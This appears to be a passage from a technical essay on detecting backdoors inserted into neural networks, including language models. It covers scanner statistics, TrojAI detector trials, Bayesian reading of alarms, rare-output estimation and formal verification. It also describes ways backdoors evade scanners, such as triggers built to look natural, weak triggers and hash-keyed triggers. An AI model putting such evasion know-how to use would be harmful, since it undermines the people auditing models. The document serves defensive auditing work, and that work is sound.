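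Finally, a scanner may miss the attacks people actually use. Developers usually measure sensitivity on backdoors they inserted themselves, with triggers of known types. Suppose a scanner finds 80% of patch triggers but no others, and only a quarter of real backdoors use patches. Its overall sensitivity is then 20%, and the limit for 1,000 models rises from 0.4% to 1.5%. Since nobody knows which triggers real attackers prefer, the auditor can only conclude that fewer than 0.4% of models have inserted patch triggers. A backdoor can also be built into the network's architecture instead of its weights, in which case it can survive retraining.

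### Choosing a prior

An auditor needs a figure for prevalence to apply Bayes' rule. Without a census, the auditor has to estimate it from judgements about the model's source, who had access to the model, and who would benefit from a trigger.

Which evidence applies depends on where the model came from. The malicious-code scans at least show that some uploaders are hostile, which matters for a model from an unknown account on a public site. A well-known name offers some reassurance, but Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can use leaked login tokens or register names that respected organisations have abandoned. Reese and colleagues cite security researchers who gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face and on a commercial AI platform. Comparing the file with a hash published by the developer rules out later changes, but not a backdoor inserted during training.

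Practitioners who dismissed poisoning in Grosse and colleagues' survey also mainly cited lack of access and motive. Fourteen said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would bother. The first reason holds for data collected in-house, except against insiders such as the labellers in the same survey. It doesn't hold for pictures downloaded from the open web, where almost anyone can gain access and the main limit is motive.

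For a model with a known history, one can estimate the prior probability of an inserted backdoor by multiplying rough figures. As an invented example, suppose 20 people could have altered the training data of a road-sign classifier. If each had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to insert a trigger, and an attempt would succeed unnoticed between 10% and 90% of the time, the prior probability is between 0.02% and 1.8%. Even with this fairly detailed history, the upper estimate is 90 times the lower one.

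For an unfamiliar model from a public site, the estimated chance of an inserted backdoor should span a wider range, and one in a million to one in 100 is defensible. Triggers may be much rarer than malicious code because they help an attacker only if someone deploys the model where the attacker can influence its inputs, whereas malicious code gives the attacker immediate control of a computer. But triggers are harder to detect, and the published scans cover too few models to rule out a rate of 1%.

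The probability that a given model has an inserted trigger depends mostly on the upper end of this range. That probability is the average over the range, which is about one in 900 if every factor of ten is equally likely, even though the midpoint is one in 10,000. Lowering the bottom of the range to one in a billion reduces the average only to about one in 1,600, while raising the top to one in ten increases it to about one in 115.

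## What a positive scan result is worth

An auditor starts with a prior probability of tampering, such as the 1 in 900 calculated above, and revises it when a scanner flags the model. How much it changes depends on the scanner's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, the share of clean models it flags. That rate can be high because many clean models have accidental triggers.

### Trigger inversion and the anomaly index

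Many scanners rely on trigger inversion, which means searching by optimisation for a small pattern that sends a model's inputs to one class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built an early scanner of this kind. They reasoned that if a small sticker turns every sign into "speed limit", the smallest pattern with that effect can't be larger than the sticker. Classes without an inserted trigger should need larger patterns. Neural Cleanse works as follows:

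1. Treat one class as the possible target.
2. Look for a small mask and pattern that send clean images to that class, using the same kind of optimisation as Tao and colleagues' later search.
3. Repeat for every class, and record the size of each mask.
4. Flag any class whose mask is unusually small compared with the others.

The size of a mask is the sum of its values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts the penalty on size as it runs so that the classifier assigns more than 99% of the images to the target class.

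The fourth step uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme values hardly affect. The MAD is the median of the distances between each mask size and the median size. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant makes the index equivalent to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

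Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes of 16, 52, 55, 58, 60, 60, 63, 66, 70 and 74. The median is 60 and the MAD is 5.5, so the class with size 16 has an index of $44/(1.4826 \times 5.5) \approx 5.4$. The next smallest has an index of about 1.

Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with clean versions. The poisoned classifiers all had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. But two of the poisoned classifiers shared a clean version, so only five clean models were tested. With so few, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

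The recovered patterns did not always resemble the inserted ones. On the digit classifier, the search found most of the inserted white square in its original place. On one of the face classifiers, it found a pattern less than a tenth the size of the inserted trigger, in a different part of the picture. An auditor therefore can't rule out tampering just because a recovered pattern looks like noise.

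### More classes, more false alarms

Neural Cleanse runs one test per class, so a model with many classes has many chances of a false alarm. If the mask sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of being flagged. With $K$ classes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.977^K$. The last column shows the threshold that would keep this chance at 5%:

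| Number of classes | Chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 2 | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 65 | 78% | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | almost 100% | 3.94 |
| 2,622 | almost 100% | 4.11 |

The experiments only partly match this calculation. On a poisoned model that recognises 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues found the true target class and wrongly flagged 23 others, close to the expected 29. On a poisoned model that recognises 2,622 people, they wrongly flagged only one, compared with the expected 60. For this larger model they used a faster version of the search, which had reduced the wrong flags on the smaller model from 23 to nine. They flagged no classes in the clean version of either model.

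Mask sizes are evidently not normally distributed. For one thing, they can't fall below zero. If their spread (1.4826 times the MAD) is more than half the median, even a mask of size zero is less than two spreads below the median, so no class can be flagged however small its mask. A threshold of 2 therefore has no fixed false-positive rate, and an auditor has to measure the rate on clean models.

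A higher threshold can also miss real backdoors. The true target in the 1,283-person model had an index of 3.91, so the corrected threshold of 3.94 would have missed it. The number of tests grows even faster if the scanner looks for triggers that work on only one victim class. A classifier with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs of victim and target to test.

### Telling inserted triggers from natural features

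Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Ex-Ray*, studied the false alarms of another trigger-inversion scanner, ABS, on models from the TrojAI programme. They found several causes:

- Some classes look alike. One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS reported a trigger that resembled the symbol of the target class.
- Some inserted triggers are large, so the scanner has to allow large patterns, which are easier to find in clean models too. The inserted polygons in the second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged over 400 of 552 clean models.
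- The scanner may have too few images. The fourth round reduced the supply of clean images from 10–20 to 2–5, and a search can easily find a pattern that works on so few. If it fails on new images, it isn't a trigger at all.

Ex-Ray is an additional check on triggers that another scanner has found. It is based on the idea that an accidental trigger consists of features that already distinguish the victim class from the target class. For each trigger, the program does the following:

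1. Record the activations in a late layer for images of the victim class and of the target class.
2. Find the smallest set of neurons for which exchanging activations between a victim image and a target image also exchanges their predicted labels.
3. Find the corresponding set for victim images with and without the trigger.
4. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, or if each set can replace the other and still exchange the labels in more than 80% of cases, classify the trigger as natural.

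The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can hide features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. Ex-Ray reports a model as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

Liu and colleagues report that this removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives. These are the results for polygon triggers, as percentages of the poisoned and clean models in each round:

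| TrojAI round | Poisoned models flagged, ABS alone | Poisoned models flagged, with Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Clean models flagged, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 72% | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% | 70% | 11% |

The improvement is large, but the combined scanner misses between a fifth and just over a quarter of the poisoned models. The researchers chose ABS's size limits after seeing how it performed on these models, so the scanner may do somewhat worse on new ones. An attacker who knows about Ex-Ray could presumably build a trigger from features of the target class, which would make it look natural.

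### The TrojAI detector trials

TrojAI provides the largest test of detectors on models whose history is known. Reese and colleagues report that its evaluation team produced 19,264 models during the programme. About half had inserted triggers, some as many as four. A trigger might work only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To teach the model this condition, the team often added the same pattern to other training images with correct labels.

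Ordinary errors and accidental triggers can both look like tampering, so the team required high accuracy and made the models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. False positives were still "a major issue". Models in general use have not gone through this preparation, so their false-positive rate could be higher.

For most detection rounds, the team divided the models into three sets. Research groups received the training models and their true status. They submitted detectors to a government server, which ran them on hidden test models. The evaluation team used the third set, a holdout, to check for overfitting.

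Each detector gave a probability that a model was poisoned. The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct answer. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of being poisoned gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99.9% gets 6.9. Research groups spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more likely to be poisoned than a randomly chosen clean one.

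In the first four image-classification rounds, the best trigger-inversion methods had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.93. Later results varied more:

| Round | Best AUC reported for trigger inversion |
|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

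The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because that round had only 12 test models. If six were clean, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold as well as its AUC. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned models follow normal distributions with the same spread. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 that catches 90% of poisoned models then flags 21% of clean ones. Reducing that to 10% at the same sensitivity would require an AUC of about 0.965.

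Detectors also did worse on unfamiliar models. When Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, many that had done well in their own round did badly. A false-positive rate measured on one collection of models may therefore not apply to the model an auditor wants to check.

### Clean models that many detectors misjudged

Reese and colleagues also looked for clean models that fooled several detectors. They took each group's best detector in a round, excluded those with poor scores, and counted the clean models that at least half of the detectors got wrong:

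| Round | Task | Clean models | Misjudged by at least half | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 240 | 16 | 7% |
| 7 | Names in text | 192 | 8 | 4% |
| 8 | Question answering | 180 | 7 | 4% |
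| 9 | Several language tasks | 216 | 22 | 10% |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 1 | 1% |
| 12 | Malware in PDF files | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| All | | 1,730 | 126 | 7% |

The table gives only a lower limit on the detectors' average false-positive rate, and the 7% is not the rate of any one detector. At least half of the detectors flagged each of the 126 models, so the average rate must be at least half of 7.3%, or about 3.6%. It could be higher. If ten detectors each flagged a different 10% of the clean models, every detector would have a false-positive rate of 10%, but no model would appear in the table.

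The figures suggest that detectors tend to err on the same models. If ten detectors each had a false-positive rate of 10% and erred independently, at least five would flag a given clean model only 0.16% of the time.

Reese and colleagues compared the misjudged models with random selections of clean models from the same round. In round 4, the only setting that clearly differed was the strength of adversarial training, which was most often at its highest level in the misjudged models. In round 5, half of the misjudged models had been trained on one of the 11 data sets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. In rounds 6 and 9, one or two data sets also appeared unusually often among the misjudged models.

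These links don't establish a cause. They were absent in some rounds, and the detectors judged many models with the same settings correctly. The grocery reviews may produce accidental triggers, or they may differ from the training data of the models used to develop the detectors. The link with adversarial training is harder to attribute to accidental triggers, since such training generally makes patches harder to find. Nobody has checked whether the misjudged models have more accidental triggers than other clean models.

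### From an alarm to a probability

Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that a model has an inserted trigger, $s$ the scanner's sensitivity and $\alpha$ its false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model has an inserted trigger is

$$P(\text{inserted} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate checks 10,000 models. If half are backdoored, it flags 4,500 backdoored models and 500 clean ones, so a flagged model has a 90% chance of being backdoored. If only 1% are backdoored, it flags 90 backdoored models and 990 clean ones, so the chance is about 8%.

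The ratio $s/\alpha$ determines how much an alarm counts. The prior odds multiplied by this ratio give the odds after the alarm. It is 9 for the scanner in the example. On the polygon triggers of TrojAI's second round, it was about 2.3 for ABS alone and 21 with Ex-Ray. The table shows the probability of an inserted trigger after an alarm:

| Prior probability | Example scanner | ABS alone | ABS with Ex-Ray |
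|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 21% | 70% |
| 1% | 8% | 2% | 17% |
| 1 in 900 | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |

About half of the TrojAI models had inserted triggers, so a detector's alarm was usually right. Most of the same detector's alarms would be false on a public site where one model in 900 has an inserted trigger.

### When several detectors agree

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the prior probability of poisoning is 1%, one alarm from the example scanner raises it to 8%. Two alarms from independent scanners of the same quality raise it to 45%, and three raise it to 88%. Running the same program again with the same settings and random seed adds no information. A new random seed can expose a pattern that the search found by luck, but a strong accidental trigger will probably turn up again.

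An accidental trigger can cause several scanners to wrongly flag the same clean model. Suppose that 7% of clean models have an accidental trigger strong enough that every trigger-inversion scanner flags them, and that the scanners err independently on the rest. If each scanner's overall false-positive rate is 10%, it flags about 3.2% of the remaining clean models. Two scanners then both flag 7.1% of clean models, compared with 1% if all their errors were independent. If the scanners detect inserted triggers independently, two alarms raise the probability that a model has an inserted trigger from 1% to only about 10%, and a third alarm doesn't raise it further.

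In TrojAI's first nine rounds, the outputs of two detectors had an average correlation of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Part of this correlation arises because good detectors agree on the right answers, so it is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks. Two detectors that give yes-or-no answers with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate have a correlation of 0.64 on a balanced set of models even if their errors are independent. Some of the pairs were also versions of the same research group's detector.

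Combining the detectors had mixed results. Reese and colleagues trained two kinds of statistical model to merge their outputs in each of these rounds. On the holdout models, at least one of the two beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. In round 8, one of them had a cross-entropy of 0.701, slightly worse than the 0.693 that a detector would get by always answering 50%.

A different kind of evidence is probably more useful than another trigger search. For example, weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model on any inputs, so an accidental trigger may affect it less. Finding an unexplained change to the training files would be even more useful.

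### Comparing a suspect with clean reference models

Neural Cleanse compares one class with the other classes of the same model. An auditor with enough resources can instead compare the whole model with clean models of the same kind, as TrojAI's researchers did in their patch experiments. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before examining the suspect model, specify the trigger family, the size limit, the possible target classes, and how long the search will run.
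2. Train clean reference models with the same design, kind of data and training settings as the suspect, including any adversarial training.
3. Run the same search on the suspect and on every reference model.
4. Test the best pattern from each model on images that the search did not use, and record its ASR.
5. Count how many reference models have an ASR at least as high as the suspect's.

If $k$ of $n$ reference models do as well as the suspect, the p-value is

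$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

The p-value is the probability that a clean suspect would rank at least this high. If the suspect is clean and was trained in the same way as the $n$ references, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ models. If the search finds a sticker with an ASR of 94% on a road-sign classifier, and 12 of 99 references have stickers that do at least as well, the p-value is 0.13 and the sticker is little reason to suspect tampering. If none of the references has such a sticker, the p-value is 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 references.

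Some later TrojAI rounds supplied only one clean model and one poisoned model for training. With a single clean reference, the p-value can't be lower than one half.

The procedure gives each model one score, the highest ASR over all target classes, so having many classes doesn't inflate the false-positive rate. However, choosing the trigger family after seeing the results would inflate it. An auditor who tried 11 families independently, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor who searches several families should search the same families in the reference models and compare each model's highest ASR across all of them.

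An auditor who raises an alarm at a p-value of 0.01 or below has a false-positive rate of 1%, but this does not mean that a flagged model is 99% likely to be backdoored. If the search also catches 90% of inserted triggers, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 48%, or from one in 900 to 9%. The auditor can estimate the detection rate by inserting triggers into additional models and searching those.

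The comparison reveals more when the trigger family is narrow, since freely optimised patches often work on clean models too.

The main difficulty is finding suitable reference models. Training 99 large models is expensive, and the auditor may not know how the suspect model was trained. Using the suspect's own training data is risky, because poisoned data would give the reference models the same backdoor and make the suspect look normal. The same problem arises if the suspect and the reference models were adapted from one backdoored base model.

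### Whether an exploitable accidental trigger is a false alarm

Liu and colleagues argue that scanners should treat accidental triggers as false warnings. Some are inevitable when two classes look alike. In a clean ImageNet model, a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing a junco's eyes and beak made the model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. They think the developer should not be blamed for this, and they compare backdoor scanners with virus scanners, which are useful only if false warnings are rare. In their view, people can still use a model with accidental triggers carefully, but should not use one that someone has tampered with.

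A driver whose car misreads a stop sign is in the same danger whether the trigger was inserted or accidental. *TABOR* (2019) describes false alarms from a search of traffic-sign classifiers as triggers of "naturally existing" backdoors, because some images with these patterns did fool the model. Wang and colleagues consider the false alarms for 23 people in their face classifier a useful warning, because those people's classes are easier to attack than the rest. Reese and colleagues conclude that accidental triggers did not distort TrojAI's scores, but that attackers might still exploit such triggers.

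The disagreement is mostly about what the scan is for, so an auditor should report exploitability and tampering separately. An auditor can show that a trigger is exploitable by applying it to new images under realistic conditions and measuring the attack success rate (ASR). This test requires no reference model or prior probability of tampering, and an accidental trigger that passes it is a correct finding. To claim tampering, the auditor needs both the comparison with clean models and a prior probability of tampering. If the trigger turns out to be accidental, that claim is a false alarm.

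The right response also depends on whether the trigger is accidental or inserted. If the trigger is accidental, training a new model on the same data in the same way may well reproduce it, so the developer has to change the data or the training. If someone inserted it, the auditor should reject the model and check others from the same supplier.

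## What a clean scan result is worth

When a scan finds nothing, either the model has no inserted trigger or the scanner missed one. The more reliably a scanner detects triggers that are present, the more a clean result should reassure an auditor. The most common check, measuring accuracy on ordinary test data, almost never detects them.

### Random testing

Suppose a digit classifier responds to one exact patch of 3 by 3 pixels, each with a grey value from 0 to 255. Each of the nine values takes 8 bits, so there are $2^{72}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, possible patches. An auditor who pastes a million uniformly random patches per second in the right place would take about 150 million years on average to hit the trigger.

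Most inserted triggers tolerate some variation, so a random patch is more likely to set them off. If the model also responds whenever all nine pixels are within 16 grey levels of the inserted values, about one random patch in 100 million works. If the trigger is a white square and the model responds whenever all nine pixels are in the brighter half of the range, one patch in 512 works. Finding no trigger with random patches is therefore good evidence against a tolerant trigger, but it barely lowers the chance that the model has a precise one.

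Accuracy on test data is even weaker evidence, because nobody has added the trigger to the test photographs. If one photograph in a million contains a working pattern by chance, a test set of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one, and the resulting error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. If the classifier makes no errors on 10,000 photographs, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for photographs from the same source. An attacker adds the trigger on purpose, so its rarity in ordinary photographs offers little protection.

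### Updating on a negative result

With prior probability $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has an inserted trigger although the scanner didn't flag it:

$$P(\text{inserted} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{(1-s)\pi}{(1-s)\pi + (1-\alpha)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate checks 10,000 models, 1% of which are backdoored. It misses 10 of the 100 backdoored models and passes 8,910 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 10 of the 8,920 models that pass, or 0.11%, are backdoored. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model is backdoored about ninefold. If one in 900 models were backdoored to begin with, a clean result would lower the probability to about one in 8,100.

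Reducing a scanner's false alarms can make its clean results less reliable. On the polygon triggers of TrojAI's second round, a negative result from ABS alone lowers the probability of a backdoor from a prior of 1% to 0.13%. Adding Ex-Ray removes false alarms but causes more backdoors to be missed, so a negative result lowers the probability only to 0.29%.

If half of all inserted triggers belong to families that the scanner never searches, a clean result from a perfect search of the other families only lowers the probability that a classifier has an inserted trigger from 1% to 0.5%. Repeating the same search doesn't lower it further.

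### Multilevel splitting

Some methods can estimate the probability of an event too rare to turn up in random tests. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted one called multilevel splitting. It needs a distribution of inputs and a score that measures how close each input comes to a failure, such as the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. A score of zero or more is a failure. The method works as follows:

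1. Draw a large number of random inputs, for example 10,000, and compute their scores.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares that survived each round.

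Each round accounts for a factor of ten, so an event with a probability of one in $2^{72}$ takes 22 rounds. With 10,000 patches and 1,000 steps per round, that is about 220 million evaluations instead of $4.7 \times 10^{21}$. But this works only if the score rises as a patch gets closer to the trigger. If the model responds only to the exact trigger, the score can't guide the steps, and the search is no better than guessing.

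Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that inputs could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Random sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest, even with ten billion samples. The largest network they tested was an image classifier with about two million parameters. There, the estimates agreed with random sampling when the event was common enough to check.

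The program stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen limit, so failures can still exist when the estimate is zero. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable against a capable adversary, because the dangerous inputs may have a probability below that limit.

The estimate is also an ambiguous sign of tampering. When applied to random patches, it measures the share that act as triggers. That share can be much higher for a clean model with many accidental triggers than for a backdoored model that responds to one precise patch.

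### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two other methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, and for each they chose 256 tokens (words or parts of words) whose probability of being ranked first by a model was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion random samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

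The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common than the original distribution $p$ does. Each success then counts in proportion to $p/q$:

$$P(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output occurs on } x]\right]$$

If $q$ produces the exact 3 by 3 patch once in a thousand draws, each hit counts as $1{,}000 \times 2^{-72}$, and the average is the correct $2^{-72}$. Such a $q$ is hard to find without already knowing the trigger. Wu and Hilton used gradients to favour text that raises the target token's score. They point out that importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so it is at least as hard as searching for adversarial inputs.

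The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find inputs that produce the target token. Its main version records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the split only guarantees that they are uncorrelated.

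Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation when a search has no realistic chance of finding the input. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a particular value of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, but you can estimate the probability of that value by treating the outputs as random. An auditor could face the same situation with a backdoor that checks a hash of its input.

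The ranking of the methods depends on how one treats estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to true probabilities that an auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the inputs it sampled produced them.

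Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the final activations instead of the text. It assumes the activations follow a fitted heavy-tailed distribution. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat extrapolation on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for backdoors would probably prefer to err in that direction. Parulekar and Liu warn that their method can find activations that no real text produces, and they don't offer it as a way to certify safety.

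*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents procedures that need no samples. According to Parulekar and Liu, these procedures can beat random sampling even for rare events, but they apply to wide, fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested a model with an inserted trigger, so the sensitivity of these methods as backdoor scanners is unknown.

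### What formal verification can certify

Verification programs can prove that no input in a specified set produces a given output. The solver Sun and colleagues used on digit classifiers can do this for 3 by 3 patches, checking one image, one position and one target class at a time.

A solver can rule out a trigger without proving every image immune. Suppose a 3 by 3 patch counts as a trigger if it works on at least 90 of 100 test images from outside the target class. If the solver proves that 11 of those images are immune to every such patch, then no patch can work on more than 89, and no trigger exists for the 100 images. A 3 by 3 patch has 676 possible positions in a 28 by 28 image, so 11 images take 7,436 proofs per target class. The certificate covers 3 by 3 patches on those 100 images. It doesn't cover larger patches or colour filters, and extending it to new images requires a statistical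 argument.

Sun and colleagues' program can also declare a model free of triggers without a complete proof, because it treats a search that times out the same as one that has ruled out every patch. Timeouts are likely because, when a patch works on one image but on too few others, the program excludes only that exact set of nine values before trying again, and there are up to $2^{72}$ sets for each position.

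They ran the program on fully connected networks with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, and used another solver for convolutional road-sign classifiers, the smaller of which has about 140,000 parameters. For larger models, they suggest training a small network on the same data and searching it for triggers. Patches found on their small poisoned digit networks had an attack success rate (ASR) between 40% and 81% on two larger networks trained on the same poisoned data. An auditor can check whether such a patch works on the large model by trying it, but a proof that the small network has no trigger doesn't prove that the large one has none.

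Other programs certify that a particular image will keep its label if no pixel changes by more than a given amount. The certificate also rules out any trigger for that image that is a faint noise pattern within this limit. If more than 10% of the test images outside the target class are certified, no such trigger can reach an ASR of 90% on that set.

Webb and colleagues tried such a program on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers. It produced certificates for changes of up to 10% of the brightness range, but only after the network had been through 32 rounds of robustness training. For limits of 20% and 30%, it ran out of memory. Later programs may handle larger networks, but Webb and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard, so its running time probably grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

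### Triggers that work only some of the time

An attacker may be content with a trigger that works on one input in five. If attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%. A scanner that looks for strong triggers could miss such a weak one. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for patterns that send more than 99% of images to the target class.

Reese and colleagues tested whether TrojAI's detectors also recognise models with weaker triggers. They used language models that the programme's evaluation team had trained but left out of the official tests because the triggers didn't work well enough.

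The models in the first group answered questions about a text. Attack success was measured by the F1 score, which compares the model's answer with the one the attacker wanted. Official poisoned models had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, while most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Every detector submitted up to March 2024 was retested with the rejected models in place of the official poisoned ones, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

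The second group consisted of 12 general-purpose language models whose triggers all had an ASR below 95%, the minimum for the official test. Four detectors with a perfect AUC on the official models gave very different results on these, and the worst did little better than guessing.

The second result is based on very few models, and neither group included image classifiers. The weak triggers were failed attempts at strong ones, and an attacker who wanted a weak trigger might build it differently. Still, an auditor can't assume that a sensitivity measured on strong triggers holds for weak ones. If a detector does no better than chance, its sensitivity equals its false-positive rate, and a negative result leaves the prior probability of a backdoor unchanged.

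A weak trigger isn't necessarily harder to detect when someone uses it. Reese and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recognise, from a language model's activations, when a backdoor was active. Across 40 models, backdoors with a higher ASR were easier to recognise, with a correlation of 0.82, but most of this correlation came from differences in when the models had learned to produce the attacker's text. The correlation was 0.48 among models that learned to produce it immediately after the trigger and −0.20 among those that learned to produce it at any later point. The classifiers learned from labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor normally doesn't have.

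### A game between attacker and defender

All these results depend on particular scanners, so a better one might leave less doubt. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how well any defender could do. In their version of the problem, the defender has to decide whether one particular input activates a backdoor while the model is in use. They describe it as a game, played with a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1:

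1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input $x^*$, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different output from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

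The defender can inspect the whole function and run it on random inputs. The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If attackers could choose $f$ after seeing the trigger, they could pick the function that outputs 1 there, then insert a backdoor by moving the 1 to another random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, and an unrelated random input on which it almost certainly outputs 0.

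The result depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number $d$ of inputs that functions in the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. With unlimited computation, the best defender's chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If $\varepsilon$ is well above $1/d$, there are cases in which the defender can do no better than toss a coin.

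Rare triggers are therefore easier to detect in this game, the opposite of what happens in random testing. The defender takes a random sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, small enough that it probably contains none on which the backdoored function differs from the original. The defender then uses the suspect function's labels for these inputs to predict its label for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output. A rarer backdoor allows larger samples, which make the predictions more accurate.

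Networks with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ different functions, so $d$ is at most 32 million. With the constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof, the defender's chance of losing is at most about $15d\varepsilon$, which is below 5% if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in ten billion. An exact patch that turns up once in $2^{72}$ inputs easily meets this condition. A yellow square that appears in one photograph in 10,000 doesn't, so this calculation gives no guarantee for it.

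### Limited computation

The defender's method in that proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow to use in practice. Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders that run in time polynomial in the input length. Such a defender can still win against sufficiently rare triggers if a polynomial-time program can learn any function in the class from examples, because the learned function can supply the predictions.

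Defence is sometimes much easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 questions deep receives one input in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at least 20 questions deep less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever the input reaches such a leaf. If the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{40}$, this alarm catches it in more than 99.9% of cases.

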